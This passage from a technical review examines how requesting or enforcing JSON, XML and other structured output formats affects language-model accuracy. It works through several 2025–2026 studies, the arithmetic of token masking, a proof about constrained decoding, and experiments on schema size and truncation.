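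Averaged over the two rows, Gemini did as well in JSON mode, with the schema in the prompt, as it did in text. It lost 8 to 11 points when the schema was enforced. The decoder may have caused this loss, but the model also had less information in its prompt, because Castillo removed the schema from the prompt when he moved it to the model's settings. Later experiments, including those of Lee and colleagues, separate the effect of enforcing the schema from the effect of removing it from the prompt.

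Castillo says that the original study was badly flawed but that its conclusion may still hold for some tasks. That seems fair, since he overturned the largest losses but the loss on Shuffled Objects remained.

### A causal test on GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express tried to settle the dispute with matched prompts and formal tests in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025), which was published at a conference in March 2026. They always asked GPT-4o for reasoning and an answer, in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML. They also varied the role they told the model to play: a suitable expert, a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. They asked every question in every combination of format and role.

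Their analysis has three variables: the output format, the instruction and whether the answer is right. Because the researchers set the first two themselves, a correlation with the third can be read as an effect. That leaves five possible causal structures:

1. Neither the format nor the instruction affects correctness.
2. Only the format does.
3. Only the instruction does.
4. Both do, which makes correctness a "collider", a variable with two separate causes.
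5. Both do, and the format and instruction are also statistically associated among answers that are equally correct. The researchers call this a collider with m-bias.

To choose between the candidate structures, the researchers compared text with one structured format at a time, using McNemar's test within each of the five instructions and then combining the five p-values. They tested the effect of the instruction in a similar way. They ran a third test to separate the last two structures only when both effects were significant.

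Their main finding is that the format had no causal impact in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a task and a format, each counted twice, at significance levels of 5% and 10%. The format had a significant effect in two pairs at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. If the format never had any effect, 24 tests would produce an average of 1.2 false positives at the 5% level and 2.4 at the 10% level. So for GPT-4o, the five exceptions are about as many as chance would produce, and one of them, YAML on Last Letter, is a gain of almost four points.

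One exception is again Shuffled Objects, where GPT-4o's score fell from 99.2% in text to 96.5% in JSON. This result is weak evidence on its own, since its p-value ranges from 0.007 to 0.063 depending on how strongly one assumes the five tests are correlated. But GPT-4.1's score fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on the same task, with a p-value below 0.001, and Castillo had found losses on it with two other models.

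### How much a null result can tell

"No causal impact" is a strong claim to base on the other tests. GPT-4o scored between 94% and 99% in text on three of the eight tasks (GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects), and a model that solves nearly every problem may have enough spare capacity that the format makes no difference. The format could still affect its answers to harder problems, and *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) did find losses on harder mathematics.

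Two other tasks have the opposite problem, because GPT-4o did about as well on them as it would have by guessing, which left no ability for a format to disrupt. It scored 48% on a set of yes-or-no questions about whether reasoning in credit decisions is sound, and 25% on OpsEval, a multiple-choice test about running computer networks. OpsEval also had only 40 questions. JSON raised accuracy on it by eight points, but this counted as no effect because the difference wasn't significant.

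A moderate loss could easily have shown up on the three remaining tasks, which were rearranging letters into a word, checking facts and predicting whether code compiles. JSON changed accuracy by about one point or less on each, which is decent evidence that it did little harm to GPT-4o's performance on them.

None of this shows that the answers stayed the same, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in McNemar's test.

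The result for o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, has the same limits. Yuan and colleagues tested it on three tasks and found no significant effect in any of the nine pairs, as one would expect if formats do harm by leaving less room to reason. But only the task on compiling code, where o3's scores stayed between 84.7% and 86.2%, could have shown much of an effect. On Shuffled Objects, o3 scored 98.8% in text and 100% in every structured format, and the OpsEval test used only 40 questions, on which o3 scored about 30%.

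Small models did lose accuracy with JSON in the same study. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.6% in text to 58.6% in JSON. The loss was just as large when the researchers kept only questions with valid JSON, so parsing errors didn't explain it. They did explain most of the loss for Phi-3.5-mini, which shrank from 17 points to 3 and was no longer significant.

Llama's 25-point loss, measured with matched prompts, is almost the same as the 26 points that Tam and colleagues found for the previous version of the model. Kurt and Castillo saw no such loss on GSM8K. They gave the model solved examples in the required format, while the other two studies only described the format. This difference may be the main reason the two sides disagreed about Llama, although no one in the dispute tested it directly.

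### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test needs at least three conditions on the same questions: a prompt that doesn't mention a format, the same prompt with a request for JSON, and that second prompt with a decoder that enforces the format. Comparing the first two conditions shows any drop in performance from asking for JSON, and comparing the last two shows any further drop from enforcing it. Kurt measured only the effect of enforcement. The test he criticized lacked the middle condition because it enforced a format that the prompt never described.

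Apart from the format, the free and structured conditions should match. If the prompt has solved examples, each condition should have the same ones, rewritten in its own format. The reasoning has to come before the answer, and the researcher should check this in the responses, because an interface may reorder the schema's fields. The researcher should also test several wordings of the prompt, given how much GPT-3.5's scores varied between nine prompts.

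The length limit can also distort a comparison. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes an impossibly low early score of 27.2% for Qwen3-8B to a thinking trace that was cut off. The same judge should score the final answers in all conditions, and unreadable responses should be counted separately. The model's accuracy on the tasks should be well above chance but well below 100%.

Finally, the results should include the number of flips in each direction, a rerun of the free-form condition as a baseline for those flips, and an interval for the difference in accuracy. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that take customers' orders, gives intervals for the difference between the same cases with and without an enforced schema. The schema lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b by 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.0 to a gain of 1.7. A loss of three points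 is therefore plausible, but a loss of ten is very unlikely.

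## Experiments that separate asking for a format from enforcing it

Several studies from 2026 compare free-form answers with structured answers whose format is either only requested in the prompt or also enforced by constrained decoding. Their results differ on whether the request or the enforcement lowers accuracy. Mathematically, enforcement could lower it because blocking invalid tokens one at a time also changes the relative probabilities of the valid answers.

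### How blocking tokens changes the odds

Let P(t | s) be the probability that the model gives to token t after the text s. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the term feasible mass, written α(s), for the total probability of the tokens that the format allows at that point. Constrained decoding sets every other token to zero and divides the allowed ones by α(s), so that they add up to 1 again:

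```
P_masked(t | s) = P(t | s) / α(s)    if the format allows t after s
```

Engineers call this masking. The format allows a token whenever at least one valid response continues from it, however unlikely that response is.

A more faithful method would look at complete responses. It would keep the model's own distribution and remove only the invalid responses. If V is the total probability of all valid responses, a complete response z would get:

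```
P_valid(z) = P(z) / V    if z is valid
```

Masking out tokens that would break a format can give very different results from limiting the model's original distribution to the valid answers. Suppose a booking program accepts only two cities, New Delhi and Rome. The model's answer starts with "New" with probability 0.9 and "Rome" with probability 0.1. After "New", the next word is "York" 99% of the time and "Delhi" 1% of the time. Masking allows "New", because New Delhi is on the list, and then blocks "York", so the program receives New Delhi 90% of the time. Without masking, New Delhi has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 for Rome. Limited to those two answers, the original distribution would produce New Delhi 0.009/0.109 of the time, or about 8%.

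Multiplying the masked probabilities along a response shows where the difference comes from:

```
P_masked(z) = P(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)
```

The faithful method divides the probability of every valid response by the same V. Masking instead divides each response's probability by the feasible masses along its own path, which are 1 and 0.01 for New Delhi but 1 at every step for Rome. Masking therefore favors responses that pass through a point where the model was likely to break the format.

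Sampling unconstrained responses until one is valid would preserve the model's relative probabilities among valid responses. This takes about nine tries per answer in this example, and far more when valid responses are rare. Researchers have proposed approximations that need less computation, but they assume that masking is the main cause of lost accuracy.

A low feasible mass does no harm by itself. If every valid response has to start with the same brace and field name, those tokens contribute the same factor to the probability of every response, so the odds between answers don't change. This matters for an example from Reddy and colleagues, in which a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and respond in JSON with a single field for the answer. The model answered 27 instead of 14, and the feasible mass was near zero at the first few tokens.

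The wrong answer, 27, is the value of 2x − 1, the first step of the solution. The schema left no room for a second step, which could explain the error as well as the low feasible mass that Reddy and colleagues blame. The model answered 14 when it first wrote a free draft and then, with that draft in its context, answered in the enforced format. On GSM8K, such drafts raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. This gain doesn't show that masking had caused the loss, because a draft makes the opening brace more probable but also lets the model work through the problem.

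### The crossed design

Lee and colleagues directly measured how much the decoder reduces performance. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics (MATH-500), science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for the reasoning followed by a place for the answer.

The free-form prompt contained only the task. The other three prompts added a formal description of the format, two solved examples, or both. The researchers ran each of these three once with constrained decoding and once without it. They left out constrained decoding with the free-form prompt because that combination produced incoherent text. They counted a right answer even if the response broke the format.

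When the open models answered without thinking, they averaged 61.5% in free form, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. With the prompt that included both the description and the examples, asking for the format lowered the average by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered the average by another 1.6. But enforcement also raised the share of valid responses from 55.7% to 92.2%.

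The researchers also tested for a significant effect in each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format. They found one in 39, and in 36 of those the request alone had a significant effect. The decoder had one in 15, including three where the request did not. Counting significant results somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the request and the decoder, because an effect of 1 or 2 points usually won't be significant on 500 questions, let alone on GPQA's 198.

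The average of 1.6 points also hides larger costs. These are the points lost on MATH-500 in JSON, averaged over the three prompts:

| Model | JSON by request | JSON enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.9 | 22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Here the average loss rises from 6.6 points to 11.0 when the decoder enforces the format, so enforcement accounts for about two fifths of the larger loss. Elsewhere, enforcement reduced the loss. Nemotron lost 24.7 points on mathematics when the prompt asked for LaTeX and 4.2 when the decoder enforced it.

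Mathematical notation may be one reason enforcement hurts performance more on MATH-500. JSON requires a backslash inside text to be doubled. If a model begins the command `\sqrt` with a single backslash, the decoder blocks the "s" that should follow, just as it blocked "York", and the model has to continue with something else. The XML grammar forbids the signs < and > inside the text, so a model can't write an ordinary inequality in its reasoning. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether these restrictions contribute to the loss.

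More guidance in the prompt didn't help. When asked for JSON without enforcement, the six models lost an average of 4.8 points on mathematics with the examples alone, 6.8 with the schema alone and 8.3 with both. One possible explanation is that fuller guidance made the models comply with the format more often, and that complying lowers accuracy.

### Flips and answer length

When the prompt asked for a format, models got wrong 24.1% of the questions they had answered correctly in free form. When the format was enforced, the rate was 25.9%. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so a rate of 24.1% means that about 15 in every 100 answers changed from right to wrong. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so about 11 in 100 must have changed from wrong to right.

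Lee and colleagues sampled one response per question at temperature 1 and don't report rerunning the free-form prompt, so up to 11 of the 15 could be sampling noise.

The flip rate was lowest when the structured output and the free-form answer to the same question were about equally long, and it exceeded 40% when the structured output was far shorter or longer. The median structured output was 162 tokens shorter than the free-form answer. The relationship between length and flip rate was almost the same with and without enforcement. Lee and colleagues infer that requesting a format harms answers by compressing or redirecting the reasoning.

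That may be right, but hard questions could produce a similar curve even if format had no effect. On a hard question, two runs of the same prompt are more likely to follow different reasoning, and so to differ in both length and correctness. Plotting a rerun of the free-form prompt in the same way would show how much of the curve appears without a change in format.

### Recovery with a second pass or with thinking

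Two-pass answering removed most of the loss. It significantly improved on single-pass structured output in 42 of the 72 combinations and made two worse. The table shows the average change from free-form accuracy, in points, without thinking:

| Model | GPQA, one pass | GPQA, two passes | MATH-500, one pass | MATH-500, two passes | ZebraLogic, one pass | ZebraLogic, two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
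| Qwen3 32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

On GPQA, two models scored 7 or 8 points higher after the second pass than with free-form answers alone. A second pass that only copied the answer into a new format could at best match the free-form accuracy. But the prompt for the second pass includes the task again, so the model can also correct its answer, or settle on one if the first pass left it unclear. The improvement therefore overstates how much the format had lowered accuracy.

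When the models wrote a thinking trace before answering, the prompt still asked for the format from the start. Their mathematics scores ranged from 3 points lower to 1 point higher than those of free-form answers that also followed a trace. Without thinking, every model had lost between 5 and 10 points. The format barely affected the traces. Their length depended mainly on the question, and at most 3% of their sentences contained words such as "JSON" or "structure".

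Thinking was less reliable than a second pass. It significantly improved structured output in 43 of the 72 combinations but made 11 worse, eight of them on logic puzzles. It also sometimes lowered the free-form baseline, which makes a small format tax less impressive. OLMo 3 7B solved 69.3% of the puzzles in free form without thinking but only 51.7% with it, perhaps because long traces hit the 8,192-token limit.

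### Essays in LaTeX

The writing test asked models for texts in LaTeX, such as essays. GPT-5.2 rated each text twice, once as written and once with the markup stripped. These are the points lost compared with free-form writing:

| Model | As written | Markup stripped | Two passes, markup stripped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.8 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 6.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
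| GPT-5 nano | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

For Qwen3 8B, removing the markup eliminated only about a quarter of the loss, which means the judge found the text itself worse. Writing the text freely and converting it afterwards recovered most of the lost quality, except for SmolLM3.

Reasoning before writing didn't reduce the loss from a required format. With a reasoning trace before the text, Qwen3 32B lost 8.4 points and GPT-5 nano lost 7.9, compared with free-form writing after a trace. Without the trace, the losses were 6.8 and 4.8. So a lack of room to reason can't fully explain the writing results. A required format might also make the finished text shorter or plainer, which a trace beforehand wouldn't fix.

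### Closed models, and a collapse

Among the closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on the reasoning tasks when the prompt asked for a format. The three newer models gained slightly on average, with Claude Haiku 4.5 up 1.2 points and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano up 2.5 each. When the decoder enforced JSON, these three also did at least as well on average as they did in free form.

The largest gains were on logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4 nano improved by 7 to 14 points depending on the format. For Grok and GPT-5.4 nano, the researchers read 100 puzzles for each model that it had solved only in a structured format. Most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors, not answers misread during scoring. The template seems to have helped these models work through the clues in order.

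Lee and colleagues conclude that the format tax is not inherent to structured output, since some models don't show it. They can't say why those models don't, because the companies don't publish their training methods. Four models are also too few to tell whether this is typical of closed models.

Enforcing a format can occasionally lower accuracy far more than requesting it. GPT-5.4 nano failed badly when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. On mathematics, its accuracy fell from 88.9% in free form to 29.5% with enforced XML, while requesting XML without enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. Under the XML grammar, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and stopped. Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, so the grammar didn't make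 the problems unsolvable. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other grammars.

### A measurement that blames the decoder

*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a 2026 book by Luv Verma, contains a chapter arguing that the cost comes from the decoder and not from the request. Verma ran three models on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds and thinking turned off:

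| Model | Free form (%) | JSON by request (%) | Cost of asking (points) | JSON enforced (%) | Cost of enforcing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | −4.2 | 93.9 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | −5.7 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 3.4 | 55.2 | 25.3 |

Enforcing the format lowered Qwen3's score by two or three questions out of 200. Verma treats the gpt-oss result as secondary because the enforced runs were noisy, and the book's scorers misread that model's output in several other experiments. The argument that enforcing a format through the decoder harms answers therefore depends on the Llama result.

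Both studies tested Qwen3 8B on mathematics with JSON output, using the same serving software, vLLM. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON lowered the model's accuracy by 9.1 points and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 6.5. In Verma's test, asking raised accuracy by 4.2 points and enforcing lowered it by 1.2.

The difference in tasks probably matters most here. GSM8K consists of school math problems that need little notation, and Qwen3 solves them more than 90% of the time. MATH-500 is harder and uses a lot of notation.

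Lee and colleagues used a grammar engine called llguidance, while Verma's chapter mentions XGrammar. The schemas may also have differed. Verma's chapter doesn't give the schema, but it must have left some room for reasoning, because Qwen3 could hardly have scored 93.9% without any.

None of this explains why enforcement should cost Llama 25 points. A theorem from October 2026 narrows down the possibilities.

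### A proof that masking can't lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, prove that constrained decoding can't lower accuracy as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The proof uses the product formula above:

1. Masking divides the probability of a valid response by the feasible masses along its path.
2. A feasible mass is a sum of probabilities, so it is at most 1.
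3. Dividing by numbers that are at most 1 can't make a probability smaller.
4. If the right answer is valid, its probability therefore stays the same or rises. It rises if masking removes any token that the model might have written along the way.

Suppose Rome is the right answer in the booking example. Its probability is 0.1 both before and after masking, so the theorem holds. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that masking does as well as it could, and here the faithful distribution would have produced Rome 92% of the time.

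Nguyen and colleagues state the proof for an answer that follows a fixed piece of reasoning. The same argument applies to whole responses, because no valid response loses probability.

The theorem depends on a premise about scoring. In a footnote, the researchers explain that an answer counts as right only if it is correct and also in the required format. A correct answer in any other form counts as wrong. Suppose a model, asked for JSON, responds as follows, and that the first token decides between prose and JSON:

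| | Before masking | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer in prose | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right answer in JSON | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer in JSON | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy if only JSON counts | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy if meaning counts | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Masking removes the prose answers and doubles the probability of both correct and incorrect JSON answers. If only JSON answers can be scored as correct, accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is consistent with the theorem. If correct prose answers also count, accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.4, because the model was right every time it wrote prose and only 40% of the time when it wrote JSON.

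Whether to count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure depends on the question being studied. A developer whose program can only read JSON should count it as a failure, because the program can't use it. A researcher who wants to know whether the format affects the model's ability to solve the problem should not count it as one. Tam and colleagues were studying ability in *Let Me Speak Freely?*.

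The strict premise can make accuracy absurdly low. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), none of GPT-4o's responses to one prompt counted as valid JSON, because the model wrapped the object in Markdown code fences. A more forgiving parser found the right answer in 95.7% of the responses. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the same behavior in other models. They admit that counting such responses as failures may seem harsh, and recommend a schema that allows the fences if the developer would accept them. That is good advice, but it implies that the theorem fails for a schema that excludes answers the scorer would accept.

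### What the gains consist of

Nguyen and colleagues also tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and scored them strictly. On GSM8K, enforcement often raised accuracy enormously. Dividing the accuracy without enforcement by the share of responses that the parser could read gives the accuracy on readable responses alone:

| Model | JSON by request (%) | Readable (%) | Right among readable (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
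| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 58.7 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | – | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.3 | 96.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.0 | 82.2 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.7 | 98.4 | 77.9 | 77.1 |

For most of the models, the last two columns are nearly identical. Llama's 30-point gain is about what we would expect if all its responses became readable but their quality stayed the same. The decoder fixed the format of the answers but had little effect on the mathematics.

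The enforced column includes a further restriction, which Nguyen and colleagues call a validity constraint. On GSM8K, the answer had to be a non-negative whole number. On Last Letter Concatenation, it had to be exactly four letters long, which gives the decoder information about the answer. When Llama 3 reasoned freely on this task and put only its final answer in JSON, enforcing the format left its accuracy at 53.6%. Adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". The rule forced a fourth letter and produced "oyaa".

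Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues about why JSON makes models do worse. Several of their models did much worse when reasoning inside a JSON field than when reasoning freely before writing the answer in JSON, even though the decoder enforced the format in both cases. On Last Letter Concatenation, Llama 3 scored 2.0% with its reasoning inside the JSON and 71.0% with its reasoning outside. Kurt had got 77.3% from the same model with the reasoning inside enforced JSON, but Kurt's prompts included solved examples, while those of Nguyen and colleagues had none.

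### Applying the theorem to Llama

The theorem also helps explain Llama's loss in Verma's test, because masking can't reduce the probability of a right answer in a form that the grammar allows. Only 55.2% of Llama's answers were right under enforcement. If nothing else changed between the two conditions, at most about 55% can have been both right and in an allowed form when the prompt merely asked for JSON. But 80.5% were right in that condition, so at least a quarter of Llama's responses must have given a right answer in a form that the grammar forbids but the scorer accepted.

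When Llama didn't follow the request for JSON, it may well have written out its reasoning in prose, with or without JSON at the end. Nguyen and colleagues list this as a common reason why models failed to produce readable JSON on request. If so, the request seemed to do little harm because the model often ignored it, and the harm from reasoning in JSON appeared only when the decoder enforced the format.

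Yuan and colleagues' results for the same model on the same benchmark fit this explanation. They found a 25-point loss, nearly as large as Verma's total, when they requested the format without enforcing it. The loss remained among valid responses. Whether the request or the decoder causes the loss may therefore depend largely on how often a model obeys the request.

Another experiment in Verma's book supports this. On a test of function calls, where a model has to name a function and fill in its arguments, Llama 3.1 8B always produced valid output without enforcement, and enforcing the schema did not change its accuracy. Qwen3 8B produced valid output 84.5% of the time without enforcement, and enforcing the schema raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%.

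Compliance can't explain every difference, since Lee and colleagues found average losses from asking for a format even though barely more than half of the responses were valid. To settle the matter, researchers would have to report accuracy on the same questions separately for responses that follow the request and those that don't.

### A result the theorem seems to rule out

In one experiment, accuracy fell when the format was enforced, even though the model already followed it when asked. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn each of 200 requests to schedule a meeting into a JSON object with the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the prompt only asked for the object, all 200 responses were valid and 91.5% had the right details. When the decoder enforced the schema, all 200 were again valid, but only 48.0% had the right details.

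Of the 104 wrong responses, 102 had only the duration wrong. For example, one request for a 30-minute meeting produced an object with a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

Ray suggests that small models lack the capacity to solve a task and format the answer at the same time. That can't be the cause here, because the model had to format its answer in both conditions. If it writes a valid object without masking, masking should remove almost nothing, and the answers should stay the same.

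Something else must have changed. The decoder's grammar may have been narrower than the schema used to check the results. For instance, it might have required a fixed field order or particular spacing, and so blocked layouts that the checker accepts. The serving software could also have been faulty. Ray found that the accuracy of another small model, SmolLM2, depended on which serving program, vLLM or SGLang, enforced the same schema. The Qwen models gave similar results on both. A developer who sees a loss like this should compare the two sets of outputs token by token before attributing it to the model.

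### Where the response stops

A grammar also determines where a response ends. Once the JSON object is complete, for example, the model can't add anything. Janghoon Lee (2026) points out in *Repair, Not Improvement* that the usual comparison counts the effect of this forced ending as part of the effect of masking, including in the 1.6 points that Ivan Lee and colleagues attribute to the decoder.

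Janghoon Lee separated the effects on a task where a model has to name one of ten tools, or answer "None" if none is suitable. The same prompt ran in three conditions: free generation with up to 256 tokens, free generation that stopped after one line, and one line on which the decoder allowed only the ten names and "None". The models were small versions of Qwen3, with questions in English and Korean. The table shows three of the results, as changes in accuracy in points:

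| Model, language and correct behavior | Stopping after one line | Adding the list of allowed answers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Korean, answer "None" | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, English, answer "None" | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, English, name the right tool | +53.7 | +5.9 | +59.6 |

In the Korean case, each step changed accuracy by about 20 points, but the changes cancelled out, so comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown no effect. Much of the list's benefit again came from fixing the form of responses. Across the experiment, it turned 698 wrong responses into a correct "None", and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, stopping early probably helped because the scorer marks a response as wrong if it names two tools, and longer responses are more likely to do so.

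The study also links the loss to the feasible mass. The forbidden tokens' share of the first token's probability strongly predicted whether masking would break a correct "None", but only when that share exceeded about half. Janghoon Lee found this threshold in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication.

These results don't transfer directly to JSON. A list of tool names restricts which answers the model can give, while a JSON schema with an open text field restricts only how the model writes them. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude function calls from their conclusions. Stopping probably also matters less when a response ends in a labelled answer field than when the whole response is a single line.

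## Experiments on task difficulty, schema size and room to reason

Required formats hurt some models' performance far more than others'. *Capacity, Not Format*, a June 2026 paper by Hengxin Fan, proposes that the loss depends on a model's spare capacity. On this view, a model that can solve a problem easily can also handle the format, while a model near its limit can follow the format only by reasoning less well.

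### The same analysis in prose and in JSON

Fan tested four closed models on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The free-form prompt asked the model to think step by step and then give a number. The JSON prompt was more than twenty times as long. The model had to restate and classify the problem, list the known values, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, work through the steps, check the result by another method and only then give the answer. Each step was an object with seven fields:

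```
{"step_number": 1, "description": "…", "operation": "…", "inputs": ["…"],
 "result": "<number>", "unit": "…", "verification": "…"}
```

Any loss could come from the extra analysis and not from the JSON. Fan therefore added a third prompt, which asks for the same analysis in prose under labelled headings. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Free form | Detailed prose | JSON |
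| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 8 points with the detailed instructions and another 28 with the switch from prose to JSON, for a total of 36. GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 and 19 points at the same two steps, for a total of 28. Sonnet lost no points. On 100 problems from the much easier GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

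### How much of the loss was truncation

Fan limited each response to 2,048 tokens. Haiku never reached the limit in free form, but reached it on 49% of problems when it had to write JSON.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split accuracy under a token limit into two parts:

```
accuracy = F × A_finished + (1 − F) × A_truncated
```

F is the share of responses that finish, and the two As are the accuracies on finished and truncated responses. For Haiku, F was 0.51, and only 4 of the 49 truncated responses were right. Its overall accuracy was 52.5%, so it must have been right on about 95% of the responses it finished. That is higher than its free-form accuracy, presumably because it finished the easier problems. This result gives no evidence that JSON harmed the reasoning in the finished responses.

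When Fan raised the limit, Haiku scored 81.7% with 4,096 tokens and 84.0% with 8,192, though it still ran out of tokens on 2% of the problems at the higher limit. The loss there was 4.7 points, which could be chance. Haiku also no longer did worse than with the prose prompt, where it had scored 80.7%. Some of the prose responses may also have hit the original limit, but Fan doesn't report how many.

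The paper reports zero parsing failures, but that count doesn't include truncated responses. When a JSON object is unfinished and therefore invalid, Fan's scorer falls back on the last number in the text, so the response still yields an answer, usually a wrong one. Fan attributes 20 of Haiku's 35 new errors to omitted reasoning and suggests that Haiku broke off its derivations to fill in the fields. But a response that ran out of tokens would also lack part of its reasoning, so truncation could explain some of these errors.

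GPT-4o-mini's results are the better evidence for Fan's view. None of its responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

### Four sizes of schema

Fan also varied the size of the schema on the same 100 problems. The smallest has only a field for the answer. The light schema adds one field for reasoning, the medium one has an approach and a list of steps, and the heavy one is the schema described above. The accuracies come from a separate batch of runs, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones:

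| Model | Free form | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

None of the models did measurably worse with the light schema, although Lee and colleagues did find losses with a similar schema in smaller open models. Fan concludes that the loss grows with the schema. Haiku's results barely support that conclusion, because its only large drop is with the heavy schema, and truncation explains most of that drop. The two GPT models do decline from the light schema to the heavy one, but the heavy prompt is ten times as long as the medium one and has more fields and deeper nesting, so it is unclear which of these matters.

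A model that followed the answer-only prompt would write only a number in braces. GPT-4o apparently did so, and its score fell to 17%. Haiku scored 89.7%, but it probably wrote out a solution first and added the JSON at the end. Its free-form solutions typically ran to hundreds of tokens, so it is unlikely to have solved competition problems that well without writing any steps. It could include them because Fan requested the format without enforcing it, and the scorer accepted the last number in any response. GPT-4o-mini probably did the same. If so, the answer-only scores mostly reflect whether each model followed the instruction.

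GPT-4o-mini's results with function calls support this reading. When Fan forced it to submit its answer as a function call, it wrote no text before the call, and its accuracy fell to 10%. When the call was optional, it made one on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the forced calls had a median of 328 tokens, not far below the 436 tokens recorded for the same model in JSON mode, where it scored 51%.

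Sonnet's 93% score with the heavy schema didn't replicate. When Fan later reran that condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its free-form, light and medium scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. That could be right, but the change would have to affect results only with the longest schema, for example by making Sonnet's responses longer so that more of them hit the limit. Until someone explains the drop, the original score is weak evidence that a strong model can handle a heavy schema.

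In Fan's last variation, the models solved the problem in plain text and then put the solution into JSON, all in one response. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% with the heavy schema to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its free-form 59.6%. Fan takes this as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete when a model does both at once. However, the JSON was also far smaller than the heavy schema. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no free reasoning beforehand, so the smaller schema could explain its entire recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with the medium schema, so reasoning first probably did help that model, as two-pass answering did in Lee and colleagues' work.

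In tests of data extraction, models also make more errors with larger schemas. In *SO-Bench* (2025), where models fill in schemas from images, every model's accuracy fell as the nesting got deeper. In *ExtractBench* (2026), none of the outputs for a 369-field schema for company filings were valid, even with the providers' structured-output modes. But models also have to extract more information to fill in a schema with more fields, so these results don't separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the task.

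### Whether difficulty predicts the loss

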